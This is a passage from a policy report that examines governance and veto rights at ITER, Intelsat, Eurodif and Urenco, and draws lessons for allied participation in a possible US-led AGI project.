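The central organisation could add to these costs by changing the design. Until 2015 it had no adequate way of compensating the agencies for this, according to the *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* by Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency. Fusion for Energy described the result as a misalignment of responsibilities, since one body decided on changes and another paid for them. Agencies therefore had a strong reason to argue against changes they expected to pay for.

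### The 2013 assessment

ITER's members must commission an independent review of its management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third review, with two other Americans. The Council restricted who could read it, but the summary leaked.

Physics Today reported that Madia's team called ITER's leadership weak and warned that the project "could drift out of control". The team also found that the central staff did not see the domestic agencies' success as necessary to their own. Science described the relationship between the two as often acrimonious. In a conflict, an agency would sometimes bypass the central managers and put pressure on them through its government's delegates on the Council. The central organisation was also top-heavy, partly because the nationalities of its managers had to match the division of funding.

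According to Fusion for Energy, other causes identified in the assessment were schedules that reflected a political wish to finish by a certain date, and the need for consensus among seven parties on a machine that nobody had built before. Small problems took far too long to solve because responsibility was split.

By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and few people believed the new date. The estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. Work on the reactor's circular foundations stopped in June 2013 after disputes over the design and did not resume for eight months.

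### What Bigot asked for

Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, became director-general in March 2015. He wrote in Nature that year that he had taken the job on condition that the post carried full authority over the whole project. He presented his plan to the Council in January, when he could still turn the job down. The Council had to be unanimous on both the appointment and the management structure, so any member could have blocked either one, but none did.

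Bigot traced many of the difficulties to the way the members had set up the organisation. Each member had a deputy director-general who ran a large department and also officially represented that member's government. Under Bigot's plan, the domestic agencies stayed legally independent of the centre, but their heads joined the central managers on an *executive project board*, which met at least once a month to settle disputes. Joint teams of central and agency staff took over technical problems that had previously gone back and forth between the centre and the agencies.

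He also wanted to control a reserve fund, which he thought should equal about 20 percent of fabrication costs. The members did set up a fund to compensate agencies for changes the centre ordered. But by late 2015, according to Fusion for Energy, the executive board was deciding how to use it, so the agencies had a part in those decisions too.

The director-general's new authority was still considerable. In June 2015 the director-general blocked all further changes that affected the buildings' design. Within months Fusion for Energy had finished the design of the first three levels of the main complex and approved the fourth. Its index of milestones achieved against plan rose from an average of 63 percent in 2014 to 78 percent in 2015, though the reforms were too recent to explain much of the increase.

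### Delay as a form of power

Building parts seems to have given the members power to delay ITER and resist changes, but little power to steer it. The vacuum vessel supports this. In 2015 Bigot wrote that Europe was to make seven of its nine sections and South Korea two, with different manufacturing techniques and tolerances. Any modification affected other components and led to an almost endless exchange between the centre, the members and their suppliers, which had already cost tens of millions of euros. He thought the division of work was a mistake, but that it was too late and too expensive to undo.

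But some of the delay gave members no influence, because it came from waiting for the central organisation's designs. Fusion for Energy had to start on the main building with data for only the first floor, because the central organisation had not finished specifying the other seven. The data for those floors then arrived late, and the central organisation kept changing the design. Some of the agency's work fell behind by up to about 45 months. Fusion for Energy had an interest in blaming the central organisation, but Madia's team also criticised that organisation for being slow to finalise designs.

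There is also little sign that members used delays to win concessions on other subjects. The disputes that Science and Bigot described were about technical standards, design and who should pay. Neither account describes a member withholding a magnet to get a different research programme or director-general. Doing so would have harmed the member too, since its own scientists were waiting for the reactor.

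Two members influenced the project's direction by means other than the parts they built. Japan wanted to host ITER and held out against the French site until June 2005. According to the European Commission's proposal, Europe secured Japan's agreement by offering to support a Japanese director-general, transfer work worth about 10 percent of the construction cost to Japanese suppliers, give Japan extra staff posts, and pay €339 million towards joint research in Japan, an amount Japan would match. Japan won these terms before the ITER agreement existed, by withholding its consent to the site. The partners later let Japan name the second director-general as well.

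The other member was the United States, which used its funding as leverage. Physics Today attributed the reforms, which included a new director-general and a large cut in the number of senior managers, partly to pressure from Congress. An Indian team had raised many of the same management issues in 2011, with far less effect. In April 2014 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded ITER, threatened to remove the $150 million that the administration had requested for the following year. The Council had already approved the reforms unanimously in February, as Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) shows, so her threat cannot explain that vote. Earlier American threats to withdraw funding may have contributed to it, but the other members also had good reasons of their own to want a better-run project.

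The conclusion mostly holds, although the members' delays were often less deliberate than "power to delay" implies. An ally that supplied cooling equipment or chips to an AGI project under its own contracts could probably slow the project and make some changes expensive. It would have more influence over who ran the project or what it was for if it bargained before signing, or held back money that the project needed every year.

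### Governance in 2025 and 2026

The seven members still govern ITER through the Council, which usually meets in June and November. Its chair came from Europe in 2025 and from Japan in 2026. Pietro Barabaschi, who was acting head of Europe's domestic agency during the 2015 reforms, is now director-general.

The project is going better. In November 2025 the Council noted that work was somewhat ahead of schedule and below planned cost (ITER, 2025). The seventh of the nine modules around the vacuum vessel was installed in late November 2026 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). Better management may be part of the reason, but the schedule is also new and much easier. The previous schedule aimed for a first test of the reactor in December 2025, while the plan Barabaschi proposed in 2024 put the first fusion experiments with deuterium in 2035 (Nuclear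 News, *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035*, 2024). The estimated cost of Europe's contribution has risen to €25.8 billion, according to EU auditors cited in Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026).

South Korea now makes four sections of the vacuum vessel and Europe makes five, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Europe originally had seven, and Article 6 required its consent to give up two.

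Russia is still a member of ITER despite its invasion of Ukraine and European sanctions. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) described the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could veto an amendment to add one. Russia's place at ITER therefore has stronger legal protection than any means Europe, Japan or Canada might have of overruling NASA on the space station.

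### How the members' rights hold up

Europe, the lead partner, needs the agreement of all six other members to choose a director-general, raise the total budget or admit a new member. The others can outvote it on lesser matters, and it has no formal powers beyond theirs except on safety.

If the members don't agree, the existing arrangements usually continue, and the approved design, cost shares and total budget stay in force. If a year begins without a budget, the draft financial regulations allow the organisation to commit up to a quarter of the previous year's amount, plus a twelfth for each month that has passed, and require the members to advance the money it needs. A single member can prevent a major change but cannot halt the project, because ending the agreement early takes the consent of all seven. An AGI ally with the same rights could block growth beyond the project's agreed budget,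 but could not stop work the budget already covered.

The members are less secure if one of them breaks its promises. Disputes go to consultation, then to mediation by the Council's chair or another neutral member, and to arbitration only if both sides agree. An agency that cannot deliver a part is supposed to give the centre the money to buy it, but no court can automatically compel a government to pay. Members also lose their physical leverage over a part after delivering it, because under the draft regulations the organisation normally owns a part once it accepts delivery.

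The rules on leaving give the junior members more protection. They can withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, although they still owe their contribution to construction. The host has no right to withdraw. An ally in a US-led AGI project could ask the United States to give up its right to withdraw too, which would be valuable if Congress honoured the commitment.

Europe could accept all this because no member gains a decisive advantage by acting alone. A country that left ITER would take home its expertise and the results so far, but it would not have a working reactor, let alone military superiority. The members do compete commercially, and Feore reported in December 2026 that the EU hopes to turn its fusion research into an industrial lead. But even the EU aims only to have the rules and financing for a first commercial plant ready by 2034. When a member blocks a decision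 at ITER, the others lose time and money. The lead state of an AGI project might believe that the same delay would let China overtake it, or that it could secure a lasting lead by going ahead alone. It would then have much stronger reasons to override a veto than Europe has had in two decades at ITER.

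## Intelsat: votes tied to use

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, carried telephone calls and television between continents. A member's expected use of the satellites determined its share of the cost, its share of the ownership and its number of votes. On the space station, by contrast, a partner's share of use has no effect on its say on the board. At ITER, votes depend on contributions, but every member gets all the results.

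Governments began signing the founding agreement on 20 August 1964. The first satellite went into orbit in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The founders meant their agreement to be temporary, and in 1973 they replaced it with terms much less favourable to the United States, which gave up its voting majority.

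### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the satellites alone. It had the rockets and the best technology, and the company it had created for the purpose had ordered the first satellite before any other country signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded they couldn't do it. According to Forethought, Washington committed to a joint system without consulting its allies or facing much pressure from them.

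The US government's main reasons for backing Intelsat were political. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man in space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. A global network would also spread American influence in developing countries, but those countries would be less impressed if the United States imposed it on them. The likely alternative was a private network owned by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. AT&T was planning satellites in medium orbits, which required expensive ground equipment. The government preferred *geostationary* satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler antennas.

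The United States also needed some foreign cooperation. A call from New York to Paris requires an antenna at each end, so other governments had to build these *earth stations* or let Americans build them. Each government also had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies.

Washington kept the United Nations out of the talks because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country in Intelsat too. Western Europe also had reason to prefer weighted votes, since it gained more from them than most of the world did, and Britain looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model (Slotten, 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*). The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

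### Comsat as member and manager

In 1962 Congress authorized the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company owned half by communications companies and half by the public. The President appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat joined Intelsat on behalf of the United States and cast the American votes.

Comsat also managed Intelsat. It drew up the programmes and budgets, recommended the type of satellite, ran the tenders, chose the contractors and operated the system. A committee of the members set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000, but it worked from Comsat's evaluation of the bids. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee had formal authority and Comsat had most of the information. The members tried to correct for this by requiring Comsat to give any representative the information he needed to do his job. Members could also nominate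 technicians to help assess designs, although Comsat had to agree to each one.

Members contributed cash, not hardware, and paid it to Comsat in dollars or a currency convertible into dollars. So no ally could slow the project by delivering a part late, as ITER's members can. An ally also could not gain much by withholding money. The founders had based contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million, and a member could refuse to pay for anything beyond that, but the others could then pay its share and take over the votes that went with it.

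Contributing money also did not guarantee work for the allies' industries. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, Comsat and the committee were supposed to spread contracts roughly in proportion to members' shares. At first, European bids seldom matched American ones. Firms outside the United States received none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). Their share rose to between 28 and 37 percent on the fourth, after Europe had begun building its own satellite industry.

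### Who could pass or block a decision

Accounts of Intelsat differ on the United States' initial share of the votes. Forethought gives 60.1 percent, but the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0 percent, and the other 18 founding shares add up to exactly 39 percent.

The 61 percent figure also fits the rule on new members, who could together take up to 17 percent of the total, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. A US share of 61 percent could fall no lower than 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83), whereas a share of 60.1 percent could have fallen to 49.9 percent, and the United States would have lost its majority.

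A majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. These matters included approving a country's earth station and allotting it satellite capacity, although the committee was supposed to meet requests where it could. A country's share of the votes did not guarantee it the same share of the capacity.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the charge for using the system and Comsat's own fee. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, or 73.5 in all. For some decisions about the first global system, the margin fell to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement.

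The 15 European members, including the Vatican, held 30.5 votes. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) together held exactly 8.5. The table assumes that the smallest members formed groups, because a member or group needed 1.5 percent to get a seat on the committee.

| Decision | Votes needed | Examples of coalitions that pass | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of those cast | United States alone | United States |
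| The 14 important kinds | 73.5 | United States and Europe; or United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and at least 4 European votes | United States; or all of Europe |
| First global system, after 60 days | 69.5 | United States and Europe; or United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | United States; or all of Europe with Canada, Australia or Japan |

During the first 60 days, the United States could pass an important decision with the votes of Britain and France, which totaled 14.5, but not with those of France and West Germany, which totaled 12.2. Canada, Australia and Japan together did not have enough votes either, so if the European members voted as a bloc, the United States had to bargain with them.

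After 60 days Washington could turn to the other three allies instead. It then needed 8.5 votes besides its own, which was exactly their total, so all three had to agree. Losing even Japan's two votes would have left it short. Britain, with 8.4 votes, could not replace the three on its own. The match is unlikely to be an accident, given why the United States had invited the three countries.

The lower margin covered only the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the first global system working. A united Europe could indefinitely block decisions on later satellites or on prices. But Washington cared most about the design of the first system, and the Europeans could only delay decisions on that.

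Europe's veto then weakened as other countries joined, because the founders' votes shrank while the required margin stayed at 12.5. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent, they, Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply all 12.5 votes. By the early 1970s the American share had fallen to about 52 percent, which implies that newcomers held nearly 15 percent. The United States could then have passed an important decision against all of the European founders if enough of the others agreed. An ally that negotiates a blocking share in an AGI project should therefore ask whether it could still block decisions after more countries join.

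The committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. This may mean that the Americans compromised to get votes they needed, but it could also mean that members rarely disagreed or that allies gave up on disputes they expected to lose.

### The duty to renegotiate

The Europeans won a promise that the members would negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink by then, which would give Europe more bargaining power. Washington wanted to keep the temporary terms for as long as possible, but it accepted the promise in exchange for early control.

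Article IX of the 1964 agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and to represent all shades of opinion in its report, not just the majority's. The United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. Whatever the conference decided, all members were to have an opportunity to contribute to general policy. The members were to aim to have the permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

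This required negotiation but not agreement. Under Article XV, the temporary terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority by rejecting every proposal. At first it offered to give up little. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US briefing paper, shows that in October 1967 the United States proposed keeping Comsat as manager, at least for the time being, and creating an annual assembly of all members with little power.

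The conference opened in February 1969 and took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the US delegation for most of that time, recalled the talks in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks, and most of them wanted an international organisation rather than an American one. In 1970 Japan and Australia, which Washington had brought in to balance Europe, put together the compromise that ended the deadlock. Washburn thought Comsat gave way because its managers saw that Intelsat had to change as it grew.

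That explanation makes his own side look good, and the threat of competition probably also mattered. France and West Germany were developing their own communications satellites, and the CIA reported that pressure from supporters of that project, other Europeans and Japan had led Intelsat's members to accept regional systems. Washington wanted a single network with as many countries as possible, and it could not have kept one for long on terms that most members resented.

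The United States also needed its majority less by 1969. It had used its early control to get a geostationary system, which by then covered the world. Forethought argues that the United States had willingly traded later influence for speed and early influence.

The written duty made the change harder to put off. It fixed a date, obliged the United States to call the conference and took the question out of a committee in which Comsat had most of the votes. But it did not by itself force the Americans to accept worse terms. An ally in an AGI project would do better to insist that the temporary terms expire if the members fail to agree on new ones. Even that clause would help only if the ally expected to be in a stronger position by the second negotiation, and it would be in a weaker one if AGI steadily increased the American lead.

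### The 1973 terms

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which came into force in February 1973, replaced forecasts with measured use as the basis for members' investments and votes. A member that accounted for 5 percent of all use had to supply 5 percent of the investment, and its vote on the new board of governors depended on its use for international calls and similar public services. If its use grew, it had to invest more and gained votes.

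No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much the member used the satellites. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors, which helped small users most. If the American share had been 52 percent and there had been 24 other governors, each would have gained half a percentage point.

A substantive decision now needed the support of either at least four governors together holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route alone, since everyone else had only 60. To block the second, it needed three other governors to withhold their support too. The United States therefore no longer had an absolute veto, but the allies could overrule it only if nearly all of them agreed.

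The members also ended Comsat's role as manager. Comsat kept a contract for technical and operational work for six years, until early 1979, but a director-general answerable to the board was to take office before then and supervise Comsat's work. Each member government had one vote in an assembly that had to confirm the director-general and approve the structure of the new staff. The director-general was supposed to contract out as much technical work as feasible, and Washburn expected this to keep Comsat involved for a long time. The allies still depended on American expertise after they gained control of the board.

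A cap like this would matter in an AGI project if votes were tied to use of computing time. The lead state's companies and armed forces would probably use the most, so without a cap they would also get the most votes.

### The Symphonie satellites

France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites together, called Symphonie. According to the CIA, they wanted to improve Europe's aerospace industry, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in satellite communications. In 1968 they asked NASA to launch the satellites, and NASA offered to do so for a fee if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. The two countries took this to mean that the United States would not launch a commercial competitor to Intelsat, and they chose a European rocket, Europa II.

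Meanwhile, the new Intelsat agreement was opening the way to regional satellite systems. A country that wanted one for international calls had to consult the assembly, which would assess whether the system would interfere with Intelsat's satellites or cause Intelsat significant economic harm. The assembly's findings were only recommendations, but the United States made its launches depend on them, so they could be binding in practice for a country that couldn't launch its own satellites.

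What counted as a negative finding then mattered a great deal. In a letter to Comsat's president in early 1971, the US State Department described two readings of the text. Under the first, the assembly rejected a system only if two-thirds voted against it. Under the second, which the US delegation favoured, a system failed unless two-thirds voted for it. If all 79 members voted, Europe would need 27 supporters under the first reading and 53 under the second. By September 1971 Washington had made its launches conditional on approval by two-thirds.

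Europa II failed on its test flight that November, and its backers cancelled it in 1973. France and West Germany went back to NASA, which launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. The contract let them use the satellites for experimental and humanitarian purposes but not commercial ones, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. The Europeans had won the right in the negotiations to set up regional systems, but without a rocket of their own they could not use these satellites commercially. The dispute over launches was one reason European governments decided in July 1973 to build Ariane, which later took most of the world's commercial launch business.

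### How much control the votes gave

The allies' votes bound the United States on commercial decisions. At first this covered only the 14 listed kinds of decision, but from 1973 it covered all substantive decisions of the board. The founders also agreed to set up an impartial tribunal for legal disputes, but the agreement creating it had not come into force when Britain printed the text in early 1966.

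Intelsat's members had little control over military decisions. In early 1964 the US Defense Department was considering sharing a satellite system with Comsat, and *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* shows that the plan became an issue with the Europeans. The armed forces eventually set up separate systems, and the 1971 agreement explicitly exempted satellites used solely for national security from its rules. An AGI project could not easily separate military and commercial uses, because the same model could serve both.

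Recommendations against a separate system were not binding. This had helped Europe in 1971, and by 1985 it helped the United States, whose regulators had approved private satellites that would compete with Intelsat. Washburn said that his country could go ahead even if the other members found that the satellites would do significant harm, because the agreement contained no sanctions.

Intelsat could not go ahead with a new satellite or a large contract unless the committee or board agreed, so a coalition with enough votes could stop it from expanding. But the 1964 terms stayed in force while members disagreed about replacing them, which favoured the United States until it decided it wanted a settlement.

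The allies could also enforce a refusal by withholding their participation. A country that closed its earth station would cut off its own satellite calls, so one ally acting alone had little to gain. But if many had refused to take part, the United States would not have had the global network it wanted. Earth stations gave their owners more lasting leverage than chips would give a supplier to an AGI project, because Intelsat needed the stations for every call. Data centres on allied territory would be a closer equivalent, but only while the United States could not move the work elsewhere.

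## Eurodif and Urenco: owning a share of enriched uranium

In the early 1970s, European governments formed two ventures to enrich uranium and divided the rights in nearly opposite ways. Eurodif built its plant in France and promised the other partners a share of the fuel. Each of Urenco's three governments has a veto and now has a plant in its own country.

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in nature to about 3.5 percent for most power stations or about 93 percent for weapons. Getting from 0.7 to 2 percent takes as much work as getting from 2 to 93, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INFCIRC/640* (2005). More than half the enrichment work needed for weapons material has therefore already been done in making reactor fuel, so governments care who receives the fuel as well as who learns how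 to make it.

### A tenth of Eurodif

Eurodif's original partners were France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden. Sweden sold its 10 percent share to Iran in 1974, according to *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025). The Shah of Iran was then planning a large nuclear power programme.

The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, described the terms in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). In February 1975 Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran's atomic energy organisation would control 10 percent of Eurodif's capital and have a right to the same proportion of its enriched uranium. Iran had to pay for any uranium it took, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's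 *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

Iran held its stake in Eurodif through a company called Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif and France owned the other 60 percent. A 1977 report for the US government, which Barzashka posted in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, gives the remaining shares of Eurodif as 28 percent for France, 25 for Italy and 11 each for Belgium and Spain. France had paid for about 43 percent of Eurodif, but if it decided how Sofidif voted, as a majority owner normally would, it controlled 53 percent. Iran's 10 percent may have given France a majority over the other partners, and Iran could not have voted it against France.

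Only France had access to the enrichment technology, and Arms Control Today points out that this could make it hard for the other partners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in a new process. French law alone governed the plant.

### Cancellation and settlement

Eurodif began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution. In June the new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium. Iran had stopped placing orders and paying what it owed as a shareholder and customer several months earlier.

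Eurodif and Sofidif took their compensation claims to arbitration, as the contracts required. They also persuaded a Paris court to freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan, provisionally nine billion francs. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982 because a foreign state's funds are normally immune from seizure. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984 and finally upheld the freeze in 1989, reasoning that Iran had lent the money for the same commercial project that gave rise to the companies' claims.

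Iran's billion-dollar loan to France became security for the companies with claims against Iran, because the money was in France and French courts decided whether France could pay it back. The loan therefore gave Iran less influence over France than a lender might expect. The judges weren't necessarily biased, since one court had ruled for Iran, and Iran had abandoned its contracts.

Relations between France and Iran were also far worse than anything likely between allies. Nephew and Clawson write that terrorists murdered Georges Besse, Eurodif's longtime director, in November 1986, that the killers said they had acted for Iran, and that one week after the murder France agreed to repay Iran.

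The dispute ended only in late 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and was demanding fuel under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was already under Western sanctions.

### What Iran kept

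In April 2007 a spokesperson for the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium". Iran kept its 40 percent stake in Sofidif, which took part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends.

The dividends were modest. Sofidif received £12 million from Eurodif in 2005, according to the Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility*, so Iran's part would have been just under £5 million. Then the UN Security Council froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and France stopped the dividends too. In 2009, the plant was producing a quarter of the world's enriched uranium, and its French majority owner confirmed that Iran still had its 10 percent share but had never received any of the uranium, as Reuters reported in *Iran owns 10 percent of French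 nuclear fuel plant* (2009).

Iranian officials say that American pressure on France was to blame and that the episode shows why Iran needs its own enrichment plants. But Iran had cancelled its order and stopped paying, and few suppliers would simply resume deliveries ten years later. According to the French, Iran then agreed to a settlement that left it with no right to fuel. France also had good reason to worry about what Iran might do with enriched uranium.

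Meanwhile, Eurodif supplied its other partners, so a share of output without control can serve friendly governments well for decades. But such a share can fail after a political break. Once France decided the contract no longer applied, Iran's share gave it no way to obtain the fuel.

An ally with a share of computing time would be more exposed in one respect, because it could not stockpile computing time as a country can stockpile uranium. West Germany had about 3,000 tons of enriched uranium in reserve in 1978, according to a memorandum by Brazil's foreign minister, Azeredo da Silveira (1978), *Nuclear Issues. Meeting at 13/02/78. Alvorada Palace*. The closest equivalent for computing time would be a copy of the model weights and enough of the ally's own computers to run it.

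### Urenco's joint committee

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones and uses far less electricity than the process Eurodif chose. On 4 March 1970 the three countries signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop the centrifuge together, and Urenco was founded in 1971.

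The treaty's text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each government, or a company it names, may hold an equal interest. A Joint Committee supervises the venture, with one representative and one vote per government and a chair that rotates every year. All its decisions must be unanimous, including those on:

- safeguards against military use, and rules on secrecy
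- transfers of know-how outside the three countries, including licences
- exports of equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries
- changes in who owns the joint companies
- the sites of major plants

The committee can issue directives on these matters, and the companies must carry them out. It leaves ordinary business to Urenco's board.

The partners also have a right of use, though not a fixed percentage. Urenco must do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if that requires a new plant. If money is short, it must still meet the order as long as the customer's country pays whatever the company and the other governments will not. The veto on exports doesn't apply to these sales, so the Dutch can stop uranium from going to Brazil but cannot use the veto to cut off a British power station.

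This partly answers the American objection that allies with a veto could stop a whole project to extract concessions. A Urenco government can block what leaves the group but has less power over what a partner needs at home. It could still object to the site of a new plant.

In the 1970s Urenco enriched uranium in Britain and the Netherlands and assembled centrifuges in West Germany, which later got its own enrichment plant at Gronau. If the partners fell out, each government could stop material from leaving its territory and would still have a plant, whereas Iran had only a claim on a plant in France.

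### The Dutch and Brazil

The partners soon disagreed. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with reactors and the technology to make its own fuel. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) reports that Brazil first wanted Urenco's centrifuge, but Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the transfer. West Germany offered a less efficient German process instead.

That veto held, but in an easy case, since two of the three governments opposed the transfer and West Germany's own chief negotiator thought selling centrifuges would be dangerous.

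The Netherlands had a harder time when it objected to uranium exports for the Brazilian reactors. It first refused to authorise them unless Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. Brazil did not join, but in January 1978 it agreed to rules for storing plutonium from the used fuel, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*. The plutonium would be stored under international rules if they existed by then, and otherwise under rules agreed between Brazil and the three Urenco governments.

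The Dutch parliament wanted firmer terms before deliveries to Brazil began in 1981. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) judged that the Dutch had little leverage, because their partners were willing to supply Brazil anyway, even at the risk of destroying the consortium. Some West German businessmen wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build at Gronau. Azeredo da Silveira reported that the West German government seemed willing not to renew the Urenco agreement. Any partner could give a year's notice from July 1981, when the treaty would have been in force for ten years.

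A member of parliament asked Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, whether he would use his own veto. Benn replied that there was "no need" for one because the safeguards were adequate (Hansard, 1978). In September 1978 the Dutch government exchanged notes with Brazil on safeguards for uranium enriched in the Netherlands. Bandarra writes that under the final terms, Brazil would store the plutonium under West German supervision, and the Dutch and British could visit on request.

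The Dutch thus got a delay and stricter safeguards, but not their original condition. They had a legal veto and a plant on their own territory, but their partners had another plant, the same technology and the prospect of leaving within a few years.

### Britain's unsold shares

The Dutch had more success when Britain tried to sell its third of Urenco. In 2005 the Sunday Telegraph reported that the Dutch and German governments were blocking a stock market flotation, according to the digest of press reports in WISE Uranium Project's *URENCO Company Links*. Britain tried again in April 2013 and announced that its partners had agreed, but two days later the Dutch economics minister said that the Netherlands had not yet consented.

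In May the Dutch cabinet agreed to sell its own third as well, but only if the sale protected non-proliferation, nuclear safety and the supply of fuel, as the Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) explains. In practice, it wanted the three governments to be able to approve new shareholders, take away their votes and dismiss directors who created a security risk. Officials on the British and German side, and some possible buyers, told the Dutch that nobody would find such shares attractive, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*

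City A.M. reported in *Urenco stake sell-off plan stalls again* that the plan had stalled again after further Dutch objections. In January 2016 the Dutch finance minister said a sale was not on the agenda.

None of these accounts describes a formal vote against the sale. The Dutch didn't need one, because the sale required their consent and they could keep attaching conditions. The market may also have discouraged buyers. Urenco wrote down the value of its American business by €760 million in 2016, partly because of a glut of enriched uranium.

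Britain still owned its third of Urenco in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*, 2026). The two German utilities that share another third have wanted to sell for over a decade, and the German government is reportedly willing to pay €4 billion for their stake (Nieuws.nl, *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen*, 2026).

The veto worked better here than it had over Brazil because Britain could not bypass it. Britain and West Germany could have supplied Brazil with uranium from another plant, but a buyer of shares would want ones that all three governments recognised.

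### Refusals and who could enforce them

On the first test, Iran had a contractual right to a tenth of the fuel but no right to decide anything against French wishes. Urenco's governments can bind one another on every matter under the committee's authority, and no chair can overrule them.

Eurodif and Urenco differ just as much in what happens when partners disagree. When Iran and France fell out, the Eurodif plant kept running and sold its fuel to others. At Urenco, transfers of know-how, exports and share sales need the agreement of all three governments. In an AGI project, the same rule would help an ally prevent the sale of model weights to another country. But Urenco's existing plants also keep running during a disagreement. A government that thought a partner's plant was dangerous couldn't order it to stop, because a directive also needs unanimity.

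Iran also had no way to enforce a refusal, because it had paid in advance for a plant in another country. Urenco's partners can take disputes to arbitrators, who decide by majority and without appeal. But any government can block arbitration by objecting on security grounds. This could exclude the most serious disputes, so a plant at home is probably better protection.

Spreading plants and know-how creates a proliferation risk. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge technology for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and he later passed designs to Libya and Iran. Iran thus obtained centrifuge designs that came from Urenco, in which it had no share, although it got no fuel from Eurodif, which it partly owned. France had kept Eurodif's technology to itself, and Nephew and Clawson see no comparable proliferation risk in that venture. The lead state of an AGI project could cite Khan's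 theft as a reason to keep the model weights in one place.

Urenco's governments have since tried to separate hosting a plant from knowing how it works. A jointly owned company now controls the centrifuge technology, and the firms that run the plants use the machines largely as black boxes. The only commercial enrichment plant in the United States belongs to Urenco, as World Nuclear News notes in *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026), and only a few people at the plant and at the US nuclear regulator have seen any of the classified design. The US government could shut the plant, but that would not enable it to build another. An ally that hosted a data centre but could not read the model weights stored there would have the same kind of leverage.

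Urenco would be hard to copy mainly because its members started as near equals. All three had worked on centrifuges before they signed, so each could offer more than money and had some prospect of continuing without the others. At Eurodif, France supplied the technology and Iran supplied capital and orders. Most US allies would enter an AGI project without a frontier model of their own, so their bargaining position would be closer to Iran's in 1975, though some make components that the project would need.

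## The Quebec Agreement: a British veto over the atomic bomb

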